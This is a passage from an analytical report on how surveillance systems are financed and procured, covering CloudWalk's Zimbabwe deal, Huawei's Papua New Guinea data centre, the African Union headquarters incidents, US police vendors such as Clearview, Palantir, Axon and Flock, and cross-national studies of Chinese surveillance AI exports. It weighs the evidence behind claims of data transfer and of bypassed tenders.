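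Remote maintenance can give the supplier access to data without such an agreement. Its engineers log in from abroad to repair faults, and an account that can repair a database can usually copy it too. The buyer can keep the connection closed between repairs, have its own staff watch each session and store the logs where the supplier can't edit them. This supervision is hardest for ministries with few engineers, which also need remote help the most.

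If the supplier hosts the data abroad, foreign law may decide who can see it. China Observers points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets authorities use a warrant to obtain data that American providers store overseas. These laws allow governments to make demands but are not evidence that they have done so. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, warns against assuming that private Chinese companies serve Beijing's interests. He adds that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the US government had already exploited American companies, including Cisco, Facebook and Google, in the way people fear China might exploit Huawei. A buyer can reduce the risk by storing data in its own country and keeping the encryption keys. But face recognition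 software normally has to work on decrypted images, so keeping the keys protects archived data better than a live system.

The last route is intrusion, in which someone breaks into the system through a backdoor the manufacturer left or through an ordinary flaw. If they use a flaw, the supplier may know nothing about it. The defences are prompt updates, independent testing, keeping the cameras off the public internet and monitoring what leaves the network. Monitoring is better at catching stolen video than stolen photographs of faces, because video takes up far more bandwidth. A thousand cameras sending 2 megabits a second each would continuously fill a 2-gigabit line, which someone should notice. A million identity photographs of 50 kilobytes each total only 50 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit office line could send in a little over an hour.

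### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

In April 2018 CloudWalk, a face recognition company from Guangzhou, announced a "strategic cooperation framework agreement" with Zimbabwe's government. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* lists what the company planned to supply, including a face recognition engine, a data analysis platform and infrared cameras. The agreement also covered a national face database and security systems for airports, railway stations and bus stations, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*.

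Yao Zhiqiang, a research director at CloudWalk, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the company was "lucky" to get the order, which came on the recommendation of Guangzhou's city government, according to Identity Week's *Chinese facial ID firm targets Africa*. The Zimbabweans wanted a package that covered infrastructure, technology and biology, not just face recognition. Zimbabwe's government signed without consulting the public or asking parliament, according to Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality?*, a 2024 study based on documents and on interviews and surveys with Zimbabwean professionals.

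The evidence that CloudWalk was to train its software on Zimbabwean faces is fairly good. In May 2018 the company was training its software on images it had collected itself while it waited for a database from Zimbabwe's government, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. CloudWalk therefore expected to receive the data and had no obvious reason to make this up.

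In December 2021, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* stated that the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from the surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China, so that the company could improve its recognition of people with different skin pigmentation. The Treasury was justifying restrictions on investment in CloudWalk, and its statement does not quote the agreement or say that Zimbabwe sent any images. However, the Treasury's account is consistent with what CloudWalk had said three years earlier.

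The evidence that any images reached China is much weaker, although many writers treat the transfer as a fact. In 2018, Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* said Zimbabwe "will share" a database of millions of faces, and Lowy Institute's *Belt Road means big data facial recognition too* said it "will send" faces captured by street cameras. In 2023, Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* said CloudWalk was "already harvesting" the data of millions of registered voters for processing in China. The headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* says the company has the faces, but the article says only that it is "getting nearer" to a database of them. The accounts also disagree on whether the images came from street cameras or the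 voter roll.

Travers calls the transfer confirmed, citing press reports and informants. One informant said that it had been speculation but that evidence was now coming out. None of the informants Travers quotes describes seeing the files or a record of the transfer. Travers also cites Yao's interview as proof that CloudWalk was already using Zimbabwe's data, but according to Biometric Update's summary, apparently of the same interview, the company was still waiting for the data.

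Zheng's 2026 essay, *Capturing the Face*, identifies that interview as the key source for the transfer and writes as though the transfer took place. But the statement in the interview is about expected data, which isn't evidence of delivery. Global Times has since deleted the article, which survives in a web archive. The deletion may mean that the company or the newspaper was embarrassed, but it doesn't show that the data was delivered.

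Zimbabwe Independent's *Surveillance to consolidate political power* reports that the deal stalled when the government learned that facial data would go to China and asked for a discount. But Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former presidential adviser, confirmed that Zimbabwe had received equipment from CloudWalk, and the journalist Dumisani Ndlela reported that donated cameras were collecting data at airports and border posts. Zimbabwe therefore probably had images it could have sent, and had probably promised to send them, but nobody has shown that it sent any.

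Zimbabwe's Data Protection Act of 2021 regulates data transfers abroad, so a regulator could in principle investigate. A human rights lawyer told Travers that the authorities were very unlikely to enforce the law against China.

### Foreign faces as training data and as payment

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers. It is trained on pictures of many people and learns to give similar numbers to pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people. If few of those people have dark skin, the software doesn't learn to tell dark-skinned people apart as well and will more often mistake one for another, which can lead police in Harare to stop the wrong person.

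Quartz and China Observers both cite MIT Media Lab research on this problem, but the lab's best-known study tested software that guesses a person's sex, which is a different task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran more relevant tests in 2019. Most of the programs it examined made more false matches among African and East Asian faces than among East European ones, but several Chinese programs did well on East Asian faces. The most likely explanation is that their developers had trained them on more such faces. If so, a Chinese company would gain more from adding African faces to its training data than from adding more Chinese ones.

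Their value also depends on the kind of image. A voter roll usually has one posed photograph of each person, which helps a developer test how often the software confuses strangers. To train the software to recognize a face in different light and from different angles, the developer needs several pictures of the same person. Linking identity photographs to street footage would provide these, so the agreement as the Treasury describes it would be more useful to CloudWalk if Zimbabwe also supplied names or identity photographs.

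Better results on dark skin would not prove that Zimbabwe had sent CloudWalk anything, because the company had other ways to get images of African faces. Guangzhou has been home to a large African community for two decades, and CloudWalk was already collecting its own images. Another Chinese company, Transsion, which sells more phones in Africa than any other, photographed its mixed-race employees, according to one of them, and later worked with the University of Leeds to measure skin tones with the participants' consent. CloudWalk also told Global Times that it had adapted its product by using three-dimensional light, which measures the shape of a face more than its colour.

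A buyer can offer data as payment if the supplier wants it. The journalist Amy Hawkins argued in 2018 that Zimbabwe's leaders could exchange their people's data for technology they could never otherwise have afforded. The Zimbabwe Independent's account suggests that the government asked for a discount only after it learned where the data would go and realized it was giving away something valuable, so it had not knowingly used the data as payment.

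No published price shows what the face images were worth to either side, so it is impossible to say whether the exchange was fair. Images would be an unusual form of payment, because the government keeps its own copy and loses nothing from its budget. The people photographed bear the risk, since they can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. If Zimbabwe later demanded the images back, CloudWalk could delete them and still keep the software it had improved with them.

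*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, measures how much government data helps Chinese companies at home. They studied face recognition companies that won contracts from Chinese police, and compared contracts in places with many surveillance cameras, which gave a company access to more data, with contracts in places that had few. Companies with the data-rich contracts later produced more new software, both for governments and for commercial customers. The economists explain this by saying that a company can use what it learns from police video in other products.

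*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the same three economists and Andrew Kao, found that companies with Chinese police contracts also became more likely to export. These contracts bring money and a reputation as well as data, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of data alone. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and the same two colleagues, suggests that the Chinese state's demand for domestic surveillance gives Chinese companies an advantage abroad.

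All of this concerns data that Chinese authorities collected inside China. It gives companies a plausible motive for wanting foreign data, but does not show that they obtained any. It also suggests that they can build exportable products without such data.

### Papua New Guinea's data centre

Huawei built a national data centre in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, with a loan of about $53 million from China Eximbank. The data centre opened in 2018 and was meant to hold the government's records. Papua New Guinea's cyber security centre later commissioned a security review, which Australia's foreign ministry paid for. The Australian Financial Review published the findings in August 2020.

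The reviewers found that the encryption was outdated, support for the firewalls had ended two years before the centre opened, and important network switches sat outside the firewalls, where remote access could go undetected. The layout also differed from the agreed design. The reviewers concluded that outsiders could easily have intercepted the data. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

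These weaknesses, like the undisclosed WiFi cards in Lahore's camera cabinets, show only that someone could have got in. The review as reported contained no proof that anyone had, such as a record of data going to an outside address, malicious software on a server or stolen files. Huawei may have left the system open on purpose or installed old stock to save money, or its engineers may have been careless. Whatever the cause, criminals and other governments could have used the same gaps.

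The lack of proof does not clear Huawei either, because if nobody would have detected remote access, clean logs would be weak evidence that none took place. But the centre fell into disrepair because the government did not provide enough money to run it, which probably limited how much there was to steal. Australia also had an interest in the result, since it had barred Huawei from its own 5G networks in 2018 and was competing with China for influence in the Pacific. That is a reason for a second review, but the faults were specific enough for another engineer to check.

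Papua New Guinea's government treated the centre as a failed investment and disputed whether it should have to repay the loan. But a loan agreement is usually separate from the supply contract, so the debt remains even if the equipment is poor, as it did for Nigeria's police network. A buyer could protect itself by having the bank release the final payment only after an independent security test.

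### The African Union headquarters

China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had been sending data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. According to its unnamed sources at the AU, technicians noticed in January 2017 that the network was busiest when the offices were empty. The AU then quietly replaced its servers. Some accounts, such as China Observers', therefore date the affair to 2017.

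China's ambassador to the AU called the report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the AU's executive commission, also rejected it while visiting Beijing. Faki's denial is some evidence against the report because the AU was the supposed victim, but the AU also received Chinese money and had reasons to avoid a quarrel. In 2019 it signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei, which had supplied much of the building's computer equipment. Either the AU did not blame the company or it saw no good alternative.

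Le Monde's account is more specific than anything from Zimbabwe or Papua New Guinea, since it gives times, a destination and a response. Several insiders spoke to the newspaper, but neither they nor the AU published the network logs. Without the logs, outsiders can't tell whether the data was taken through a backdoor in the equipment, through a maintenance account or in an ordinary hack. A destination in Shanghai doesn't show who received the data, because intruders often route traffic through rented or hijacked servers.

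Other governments could also spy in Addis Ababa. Gagliardone describes how Ethiopia built its telephone network with more than $3 billion in Chinese loans, learned from the US National Security Agency how to tap online communications, and bought spyware from European companies.

There is better evidence for a later incident. In December 2020 Reuters reported on an internal AU memo about hackers who had been copying video from the headquarters' security cameras. Japanese cyber security specialists had warned the AU at the start of that year, and its staff traced the traffic to a group of servers in the basement of an annexe. The hackers had hidden the transfers among normal working-hours traffic. The specialists linked the activity to a group called Bronze President, which researchers believe is Chinese. China denied involvement.

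This is the strongest of the cases because the AU's own staff documented in the memo that footage was leaving. But it points to intrusion by suspected Chinese spies rather than a supplier collecting data from its customer. Reuters did not report that Huawei had helped or that the hackers needed a flaw in Chinese equipment, and a camera network from an American or European company might have been just as easy to break into.

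## United States: free trials and bundled contracts for police

American police forces buy most of their surveillance technology from American companies, without loans from foreign banks. The companies still use familiar sales methods, offering a free trial, a donation, a first year at a fraction of the full price, or one contract for everything. If tenders disappear and data spreads in the United States too, Chinese suppliers and loans cannot fully explain those outcomes.

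### Clearview AI's trial accounts

Clearview AI, a New York company, compares a photograph with more than 3 billion pictures that it copied from social media and other websites. Until March 2020 almost any officer could open a trial account, usually with unlimited searches for 30 days, and the company told users to "run wild". It hoped that officers who liked the product would persuade their departments to pay for it. Free accounts needed no purchase order, so the company did not have to win a tender or persuade a council. Often the officers' superiors did not know about the accounts.

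In 2021 BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on leaked data about face recognition searches up to February 2020. The data lists 1,803 public agencies, more than 7,000 users and almost 340,000 searches. The agencies include schools and health bodies as well as police forces, and some searches were demonstrations at trade shows. BuzzFeed News warns that a listing does not confirm use or approval. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not respond.

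Thirty-four agencies said they had found staff using Clearview without approval. The true number is probably higher, because most agencies never answered and 69 first denied any use, then discovered some. In Tacoma, Washington, an officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial. In Alameda, California, the council banned face recognition in December 2019, but police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020.

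Many departments stopped using the software when the trial ended, some because it rarely found anyone in grainy footage. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid $4,000 for a year and was reconsidering. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose staff had run more than 8,000 searches, signed a $224,000 contract in August 2020. Leaving was easy because the police had no equipment to return and no archive to move. The trials therefore did more to remove control over who could search for whom than to make police dependent on the software.

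Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said the company had helped thousands of agencies solve crimes, including child exploitation and murder, but gave no specific examples. ICE and two police forces told BuzzFeed News that they had used Clearview in cases involving child predators. In March 2020, Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for trials. In 2021, Utah's legislature passed a bill that bars state agencies from accepting free trials of face recognition.

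### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

In February 2012 the mayor of New Orleans, Mitch Landrieu, accepted free use of software from Palantir, a data-analysis company with large contracts from American intelligence agencies. A police force can pay millions of dollars a year for such software and support. According to Type Investigations (2018), analysts used Palantir's software to connect people through gang records, social media, jail telephone calls and the cards officers filled in after stopping someone, even without an arrest. They listed about 3,900 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence, as attackers or victims.

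Because Palantir donated the software, the city held no tender. The council had no power to approve police contracts, and the free software did not appear in the budget, where members might have noticed it. Six years later, Jason Williams, the council's president, had still never heard of the arrangement. It was not strictly secret, however. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, notes that Palantir and city officials occasionally discussed it, including at a conference on big data.

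The city also gave Palantir free access to criminal and other municipal records to train its forecasting software. The evidence that a supplier obtained a customer's data is firmer here than in Zimbabwe, where nobody has shown that CloudWalk received the face images it expected. Palantir gained a reference customer too. In 2014 it cited "proven outcomes" in New Orleans when it tried, unsuccessfully, to sell Chicago's police a $3 million package. An evaluation by two University of Cincinnati professors offers little support for that claim. Homicides fell across New Orleans after the city's anti-violence programme began, but there was no statistically significant fall in the neighbourhoods it targeted.

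The city extended the free period three times. Two weeks after reporters revealed the arrangement, Landrieu's office said it would not renew it again, Type Investigations reported in March 2018. There is no sign that the city paid an exit fee or struggled without the software. The arrangement may have harmed defendants more than the city. Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted of racketeering, argued that prosecutors should have disclosed any Palantir analysis of him, and a judge granted subpoenas for records about the software. The district attorney's office said the software had played no part in the case.

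### Axon's free year and what followed

In April 2017, the stun gun maker Taser International renamed itself Axon and offered every American police officer a body camera. It promised the hardware, software, data storage, training and support free for a year (Axon, 2017). The offer included a licence for Evidence.com, the company's online evidence store, according to Route Fifty (2017).

At the end of the year, a department could return everything or buy it. News 9 (2017) put the price at about $600 per officer for the camera and docking station, plus roughly $80 per officer each month for storage. A force of 100 officers would pay about $60,000 once for equipment and about $96,000 a year for storage, so its storage spending would exceed its equipment spending within eight months.

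A police chief could accept the offer without asking for money. By the time the council had to vote on a purchase, officers had trained on the cameras and a year of evidence was on Axon's servers. The department could return the cameras at no charge, but it still had to keep or move video that courts might need for years. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, points out that Axon earned far more from storage than from cameras and already held at least three-quarters of the market. However, the free year also let a small force find out whether cameras reduced complaints before spending anything.

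Axon has since sold cameras, stun guns and storage together in contracts that commonly run for five years or more. In 2024 it added a package of AI tools, including Draft One, which drafts police reports from camera audio. In 2017, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had relayed a report that the free offer would bring Axon more video for its AI business.

A bundle can hurt competitors even when it saves the buyer money. Suppose a police force can buy stun guns for $100 and cameras for $100, or both from the same company for $150. A rival that makes only cameras would have to sell them for $50 to match the offer. The police save money now, but they may pay more later if the rival leaves the market.

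The main antitrust cases against Axon have focused on its 2018 purchase of Vievu, a competing camera maker, rather than on its bundles. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the purchase in 2020 and dropped the case in 2023 without a ruling on whether the purchase had harmed competition. Also in 2023, Baltimore, Howell Township in New Jersey and Augusta, Maine, brought proposed class actions alleging that Axon had monopolised the market and overcharged them. A ruling against the purchase would not settle whether Axon's bundles are lawful.

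### Flock Safety's subscriptions

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, rents out cameras that photograph the backs of passing cars. Its software reads the number plate and records the make, colour and details such as bumper stickers, so officers can search for a car without knowing its plate number. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Flock has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

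Flock Safety presents avoiding tenders as an advantage of its largest bundle. The company's *A Tale of Two Cities* (2025) describes a subscription that covers every Flock product in a single contract, with payments over five to ten years and the biggest discounts at the start. It contrasts this with a city that needs a separate tender, budget request and approval for each new tool. The single contract saves staff time, but it also means that a council may vote once and receive new kinds of surveillance for a decade.

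Everett, Washington, bought something close to a paid trial of Flock's police drones. The City of Everett's *Unmanned Air Support as a Service (UASaaS) Program* (2025) sets the first year's price at $50,000 and lets the city leave during that year without penalty. The price then rises to $457,133 for the second year, and the city has to pay for the rest of the term even if it no longer wants the drones. A later version reduced the second payment to $450,000. The council approved the deal, which carried little risk as long as the city decided before the first year ended whether to keep the drones.

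Other buyers avoid holding their own tender by joining a purchasing cooperative, which lets many public agencies buy through one existing contract. A quotation from the reseller Insight (2023), in the records of Troy, Michigan, offers Flock's products this way. It says registration takes less than five minutes and mentions a fee for ending the two-year term early.

### One contract worked through

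Monroe, a small city in Washington state, signed a contract for 22 licence-plate cameras in March 2025. The council had funded the cameras in its two-year budget the previous November and approved the contract itself, according to the City of Monroe's *Flock Safety Camera Program*. The city did not invite rival bids. The City of Monroe's *Resolution No. 2025-007* (2025) justifies this partly on the ground that Flock is the only authorised supplier of Flock cameras, a reason that could be used to avoid a tender for almost any branded product.

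The contract with Flock Safety sets these prices.

| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| 22 cameras, first year | 66,000 |
| Installation, after a discount | 7,767 |
| 22 cameras, second year | 66,000 |
| Price before tax | 139,767 |
| Estimated tax | 13,138 |
| Total for 24 months | 152,905 |

Each camera costs $3,000 a year. In 2021 the small Missouri city of Pasadena Hills paid $2,500 per camera, according to Flock Safety's *Order Form* (2021). US inflation would explain about that much of an increase, so these two contracts are not evidence that Flock raised its prices beyond inflation as it grew.

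After 24 months, the contract automatically renews for another 24 unless either side gives notice at least 30 days before the end. Flock can change the price with 60 days' notice, which leaves the city as little as a month to decide whether to accept. If the contract renews at the old price, Monroe owes another $132,000 before tax.

Monroe cannot end its contract with Flock early just because it has changed its mind. It can terminate if Flock breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach within 30 days, or if Flock becomes insolvent. Most importantly, the city can end the contract with 30 days' notice and no penalty if the council does not appropriate the money. The two-year budget already included the cameras, so the council would probably have to amend it to end the contract this way during the first term.

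Flock owns the cameras, and the city may not move or remove them. The city owns the images, which Flock normally deletes after 30 days, but Flock can permanently use anonymised data, including to train its software. It may also give footage to the authorities or others if the law requires it, or if Flock believes in good faith that this is necessary for reasons such as security or an emergency.

### When somebody else pays

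Outside money can make a council's decision easier. Lynnwood Times (2026) reports that Washington State's car theft prevention authority gave the city of Lynnwood $132,700 for its Flock cameras, and the city paid the other $38,453.50, or 22 per cent of the cost. Like a soft loan, such a grant reduces what the buyer must pay at the start, but the city never has to repay it.

Federal grants helped create the market for predictive policing. From 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US justice department, paid for trials of crime forecasting. Its grants supported programmes in Chicago and Los Angeles. Chicago's police also hoped to pay for Palantir's package with money from the Department of Homeland Security.

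Police foundations are private charities that raise money for a police force. According to Type Investigations, Palantir's arrangement with the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) went through such a foundation, which avoided the public procurement process. When a foundation makes a gift, the city council has little to vote on, though the city may have to pay for later years.

A funder can also end a programme by withdrawing its money. In September 2026, after the governor of Texas told state agencies to stop funding plate readers, Plano switched off its cameras. Hewitt, another Texas city, ended its contract because it had lost state money, and Stephens County cancelled its cameras before installing them.

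### Where the plate records went

A police force with Flock cameras can let other forces search its records, and one search can cover many cities. This makes the product much more useful for following a stolen car across a state, but it also lets a distant officer look up a local driver for reasons that the city's own rules forbid.

Mountain View, California, designed its pilot to exclude federal immigration officers and agencies from other states. But an audit found that Flock had enabled a nationwide setting, which gave access to federal agencies including the Air Force. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026), a civilian oversight body, a statewide setting had also been active on 29 of the 30 cameras. More than 250 Californian agencies used the statewide setting to run about 600,000 unauthorised searches, which made up most of the known misuse.

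Immigration searches caused more anger. Police in Dayton, Ohio, found more than 7,000 immigration searches by outside agencies, according to Rogelberg's *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* (2026). The figure probably counts searches that covered many cities at once, so it is not a count of Dayton drivers. In Washington state, officers from elsewhere searched local records for immigration purposes, in some cases apparently for ICE. The Daily Herald's *Mountlake Terrace cancels Flock Safety contract* (2025) reports that local police often did not know federal agencies had access to their networks.

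The Illinois secretary of state alleged that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access through a pilot programme. SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* overstates this allegation by saying Flock was "found guilty".

Flock denies having contracts with ICE and says that its customers decide which agencies can see their data. That does not explain the case of Mountain View, which had refused to share its data. After complaints from Santa Cruz, Flock disabled national searches for Californian agencies and stopped them from making sharing agreements with forces outside the state. It also began blocking searches that mention immigration or ICE, Fortune (2026) reports. Unlike the first two changes, this word filter works only if officers give the real reason for a search.

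Some misuse does not involve federal agencies. A computer technician at the University of Georgia's police department made 85 unauthorised searches, some about a hit-and-run involving his wife, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce* (2026).

### The cities that left, and the case for staying

The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, counts 284 local governments that cancelled or did not renew a contract between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. The count excludes governments that only paused or changed supplier. The firm campaigns against the cameras, but it gives a date and source for each entry. It classes 21 of the 30 entries for October 2026 as early terminations, so contracts like Monroe's have not stopped cities from leaving mid-term.

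The cost of cancelling a contract depends on who paid for it at the start. Mountlake Terrace, a Washington city, owed $27,000 of a two-year, $54,000 contract when it cancelled in December 2025. Nearby Edmonds ended its contract at no cost because a state grant had paid for its cameras (The Daily Herald, 2026).

Ending a contract can also cause problems that aren't financial. When the LAPD let its agreement with Flock lapse in June 2026, it lost access to the records Flock stored. Within days of announcing the break, it was negotiating a new contract under which the department would own all the data and Flock could neither share it nor use it to train AI. The LAPD also gets license plate data from Axon and Motorola, so it could bargain from a stronger position than a small town. Plymouth cancelled its contract, but a month later Flock had not said when it would collect its cameras, and the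 police chief unplugged them (Feder (2026), in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*).

Richmond, Virginia, will not renew its Flock Safety contract in 2027 because, its mayor said, the system is "less useful" now that other local governments have dropped it. In November 2026 Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 against renewing its contract (Matos 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). The next month Flock cut 391 jobs, 28 per cent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. It also promised new safeguards but did not explain how they would work.

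Supporters of the cameras can point to solved crimes and a low initial price. The LAPD's chief calls plate readers "very valuable" for finding violent offenders and stolen cars. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dunwoody, a Georgia city that has lost shops to theft, renewed its contract after delaying the vote twice and negotiating more safeguards. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, is leaving Flock but gave its police 120 days to find another supplier, so it objects to the data sharing rather than to the cameras.

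The figures for crime are less convincing. Flock says burglaries fell 56 per cent in a year in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, and 15 per cent in a neighbouring city without its products. This comparison is stronger evidence than the before-and-after claims that suppliers made in Kenya, but Flock chose both cities and does not name the second, and burglary figures for a place of 50,000 people can vary widely from year to year. In Lynnwood, car thefts fell 58.7 per cent over four months, too short a period to rule out chance or a wider decline. Plate readers help police find particular cars, but it is still unclear how much crime they prevent.

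### What a foreign loan adds

Surveillance deals can bypass competitive tenders even without a Chinese lender. Monroe named a sole supplier, New Orleans accepted a gift, and Clearview's free trials let officers start using its software without asking the officials who sign contracts. In all three cases, the offer appealed to police or a mayor who wanted the product and did not have to justify a large bill, much like the interior ministries that bought safe city systems.

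The evidence of data leaving the buyer's control is also stronger in the United States than in most of the Chinese cases. That does not make American suppliers worse, because Mountain View could audit its searches and publish the result, while Zimbabwe has published nothing comparable about its images. Mountain View is also a clearer example than Serbia of a supplier changing police practice, because a setting in Flock's software overrode the city's own written rules for more than a year without anyone proposing a new law.

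The biggest difference is how easily the buyer can leave the deal. A council that loses confidence in Flock can refuse to fund the next year, and at worst it owes the rest of a short contract. Nigeria has to repay China Eximbank until 2030 even if none of the cameras work. Some of that difference comes from the loan, which pays the supplier at the start and leaves the state with a debt that it cannot cancel by a vote. The rest comes from elected councils, public hearings and local reporters, which Nigeria would not have gained by borrowing from an American bank.

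## What the cross-national studies show

Finding out whether cheap credit makes governments in general more likely to buy surveillance systems requires comparing governments that were offered it with governments that were not. The history of a single deal can show who lent the money and what became of the cameras, but it can't provide that comparison. Two statistical studies come closest. Beraja and colleagues, the economists who studied Chinese police contracts, examined who sells surveillance AI to whom. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter examined what governments did after they received Huawei projects. The two teams reach opposite conclusions about whether Chinese aid predicts who gets Chinese technology.

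### Counting 1,636 deals

Beraja and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2023. The 2025 version covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. The economists started with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 survey of AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed that 313 of them described actual deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of companies in the survey and of other surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them.

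Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215. In smart city systems, Chinese companies made 158 deals and German companies came second with 124. The count includes sales to private companies because the economists reasoned that governments often buy through local intermediaries. They found a price for only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among those, the median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the median contract from elsewhere $21.5 million. The economists had no data on how the buyers paid.

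Most of the information comes from company announcements, and an American company may prefer not to advertise a sale to a dictator. The economists excluded all American deals, compared China with the rest of the world again, and got much the same results.

### China's advantage and its customers

China exports a great deal of everything, so a long list of Chinese AI deals would not by itself be remarkable. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared AI with 16 customs categories that they associate with frontier technologies such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they asked whether the first had sold the second anything at all in that category. China's advantage is then a difference between two differences:

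advantage = (China's AI − China's other frontier goods) − (other exporters' AI − other exporters' other frontier goods)

Each term is the probability that an exporter sells to a given country, adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them. The result is 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance, is 0.030. Two standard errors either way is a range of roughly 41 to 53 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The same calculation for the United States, the second-largest exporter, gives a figure more than 10 points lower. For smart city deals alone, China's advantage is 38 points.

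The data on AI deals come from press releases and the data on other goods from customs records, which is the main weakness. Comparing exporters with one another removes any bias from this mismatch that affects them all equally. It would not remove the bias that arises if Chinese companies are more likely than others to announce their foreign sales.

The economists then looked only at China's exports and which countries bought them. They grouped every country that scores below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, as "autocracies and weak democracies". China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in this group than to a mature democracy (coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103). The paper describes this as a 22 per cent increase, but if China sold to 40 per cent of mature democracies, it would sell to about 62 per cent of the others. The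 plausible range is wide, from about 2 to 42 percentage points. American exports show no detectable difference between the two groups (−0.015, standard error 0.077).

One innocent explanation could be that American companies stopped selling to such governments and left the market to China. Microsoft, IBM and Google did adopt restrictions of this kind, the earliest in 2018. But American exports already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points in deals made before then. China's tilt in the same period was 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099, which is compatible with no tilt. The paper prints the same Chinese figures for a different check that uses only the deals in the Carnegie sources, so either both checks use the same Chinese deals or one of the tables contains a copying error.

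Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies imported surveillance AI in an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Once the economists adjust for GDP and distance, the two groups are about equally likely to buy it from a given exporter. But autocracies and weak democracies buy fewer other frontier goods, and they turn to China for surveillance AI.

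### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy these systems to control their citizens, they should buy more when there is more unrest. To test this, Beraja and colleagues used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. Their measure of unrest includes investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

The economists compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in calmer years. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the probability of importing surveillance AI from China in the same year rose by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 4.1). The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 15 points, so the result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the economists allowed each country its own trend over time, the estimate rose to 9.4 points (standard error 4.7),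 which just reaches the threshold. They found no such rise in mature democracies, and no sign that governments bought the technology before unrest increased.

The paper finds no significant rise in purchases from the United States by governments facing unrest, and concludes that these governments want Chinese technology in particular. But the American estimate, 0.110 with a standard error of 0.152, is too imprecise to support a contrast with China.

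In years of unrest, these governments also imported more Chinese weapons, but Chinese investment and construction in their countries did not increase. Their surveillance purchases therefore do not appear to be a by-product of a general increase in Chinese money. However, loans for cameras are a small part of these flows and could rise without noticeably changing the total.

Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline more. The economists who found this suggest that governments tightening their control both import the technology and weaken elections. They do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar but less certain decline. When the economists counted only smart city systems, the link with worse elections was too weak to distinguish from chance.

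### The test of Chinese aid

Countries that receive Chinese aid may favor Chinese cameras, for instance because the cameras fit infrastructure that China has already financed. If autocracies get more of this aid, that could explain why they buy more from China. To test this, Beraja and colleagues added each country's total Chinese aid to their calculation.

A one-standard-deviation increase in aid changed the probability of importing surveillance AI, relative to other frontier goods, by only 0.004, with a standard error of 0.049. Accounting for aid barely changed the tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies, which went from 0.222 to 0.218. This is the most relevant published result on whether money explains the trade, and it counts against the idea that aid recipients in general become customers for surveillance.

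But the estimate of 0.4 points does not rule out a moderate effect, because the range runs from about minus 9 points to plus 10. The economists also tried narrower definitions of aid and describe the results as similar. For the category they call finance, which is the closest to this report's subject, the estimate was 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.1. That falls just short of significance, but it is considerably stronger evidence of an effect than the 0.4-point estimate.

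Total aid is also a poor measure of vendor financing because it includes money for roads, hospitals and power stations. A government could receive billions and still pay cash for its cameras, while another could receive little except one soft loan tied to a police network. The paper raises the possibility that China subsidises AI exports to friendly autocracies as a matter of foreign policy, but says, "Our data do not allow us to directly test for this."

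### What governments did after Huawei arrived

Carter and Carter started with AidData's records of Chinese development finance, which list 153 Huawei projects worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects account for 90 per cent of the value. The median project was worth $1.2 million. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, including a $300 million supplier credit that Huawei gave a state telephone company in 2009. Costa Rica, a stable democracy, received the fourth-largest amount.

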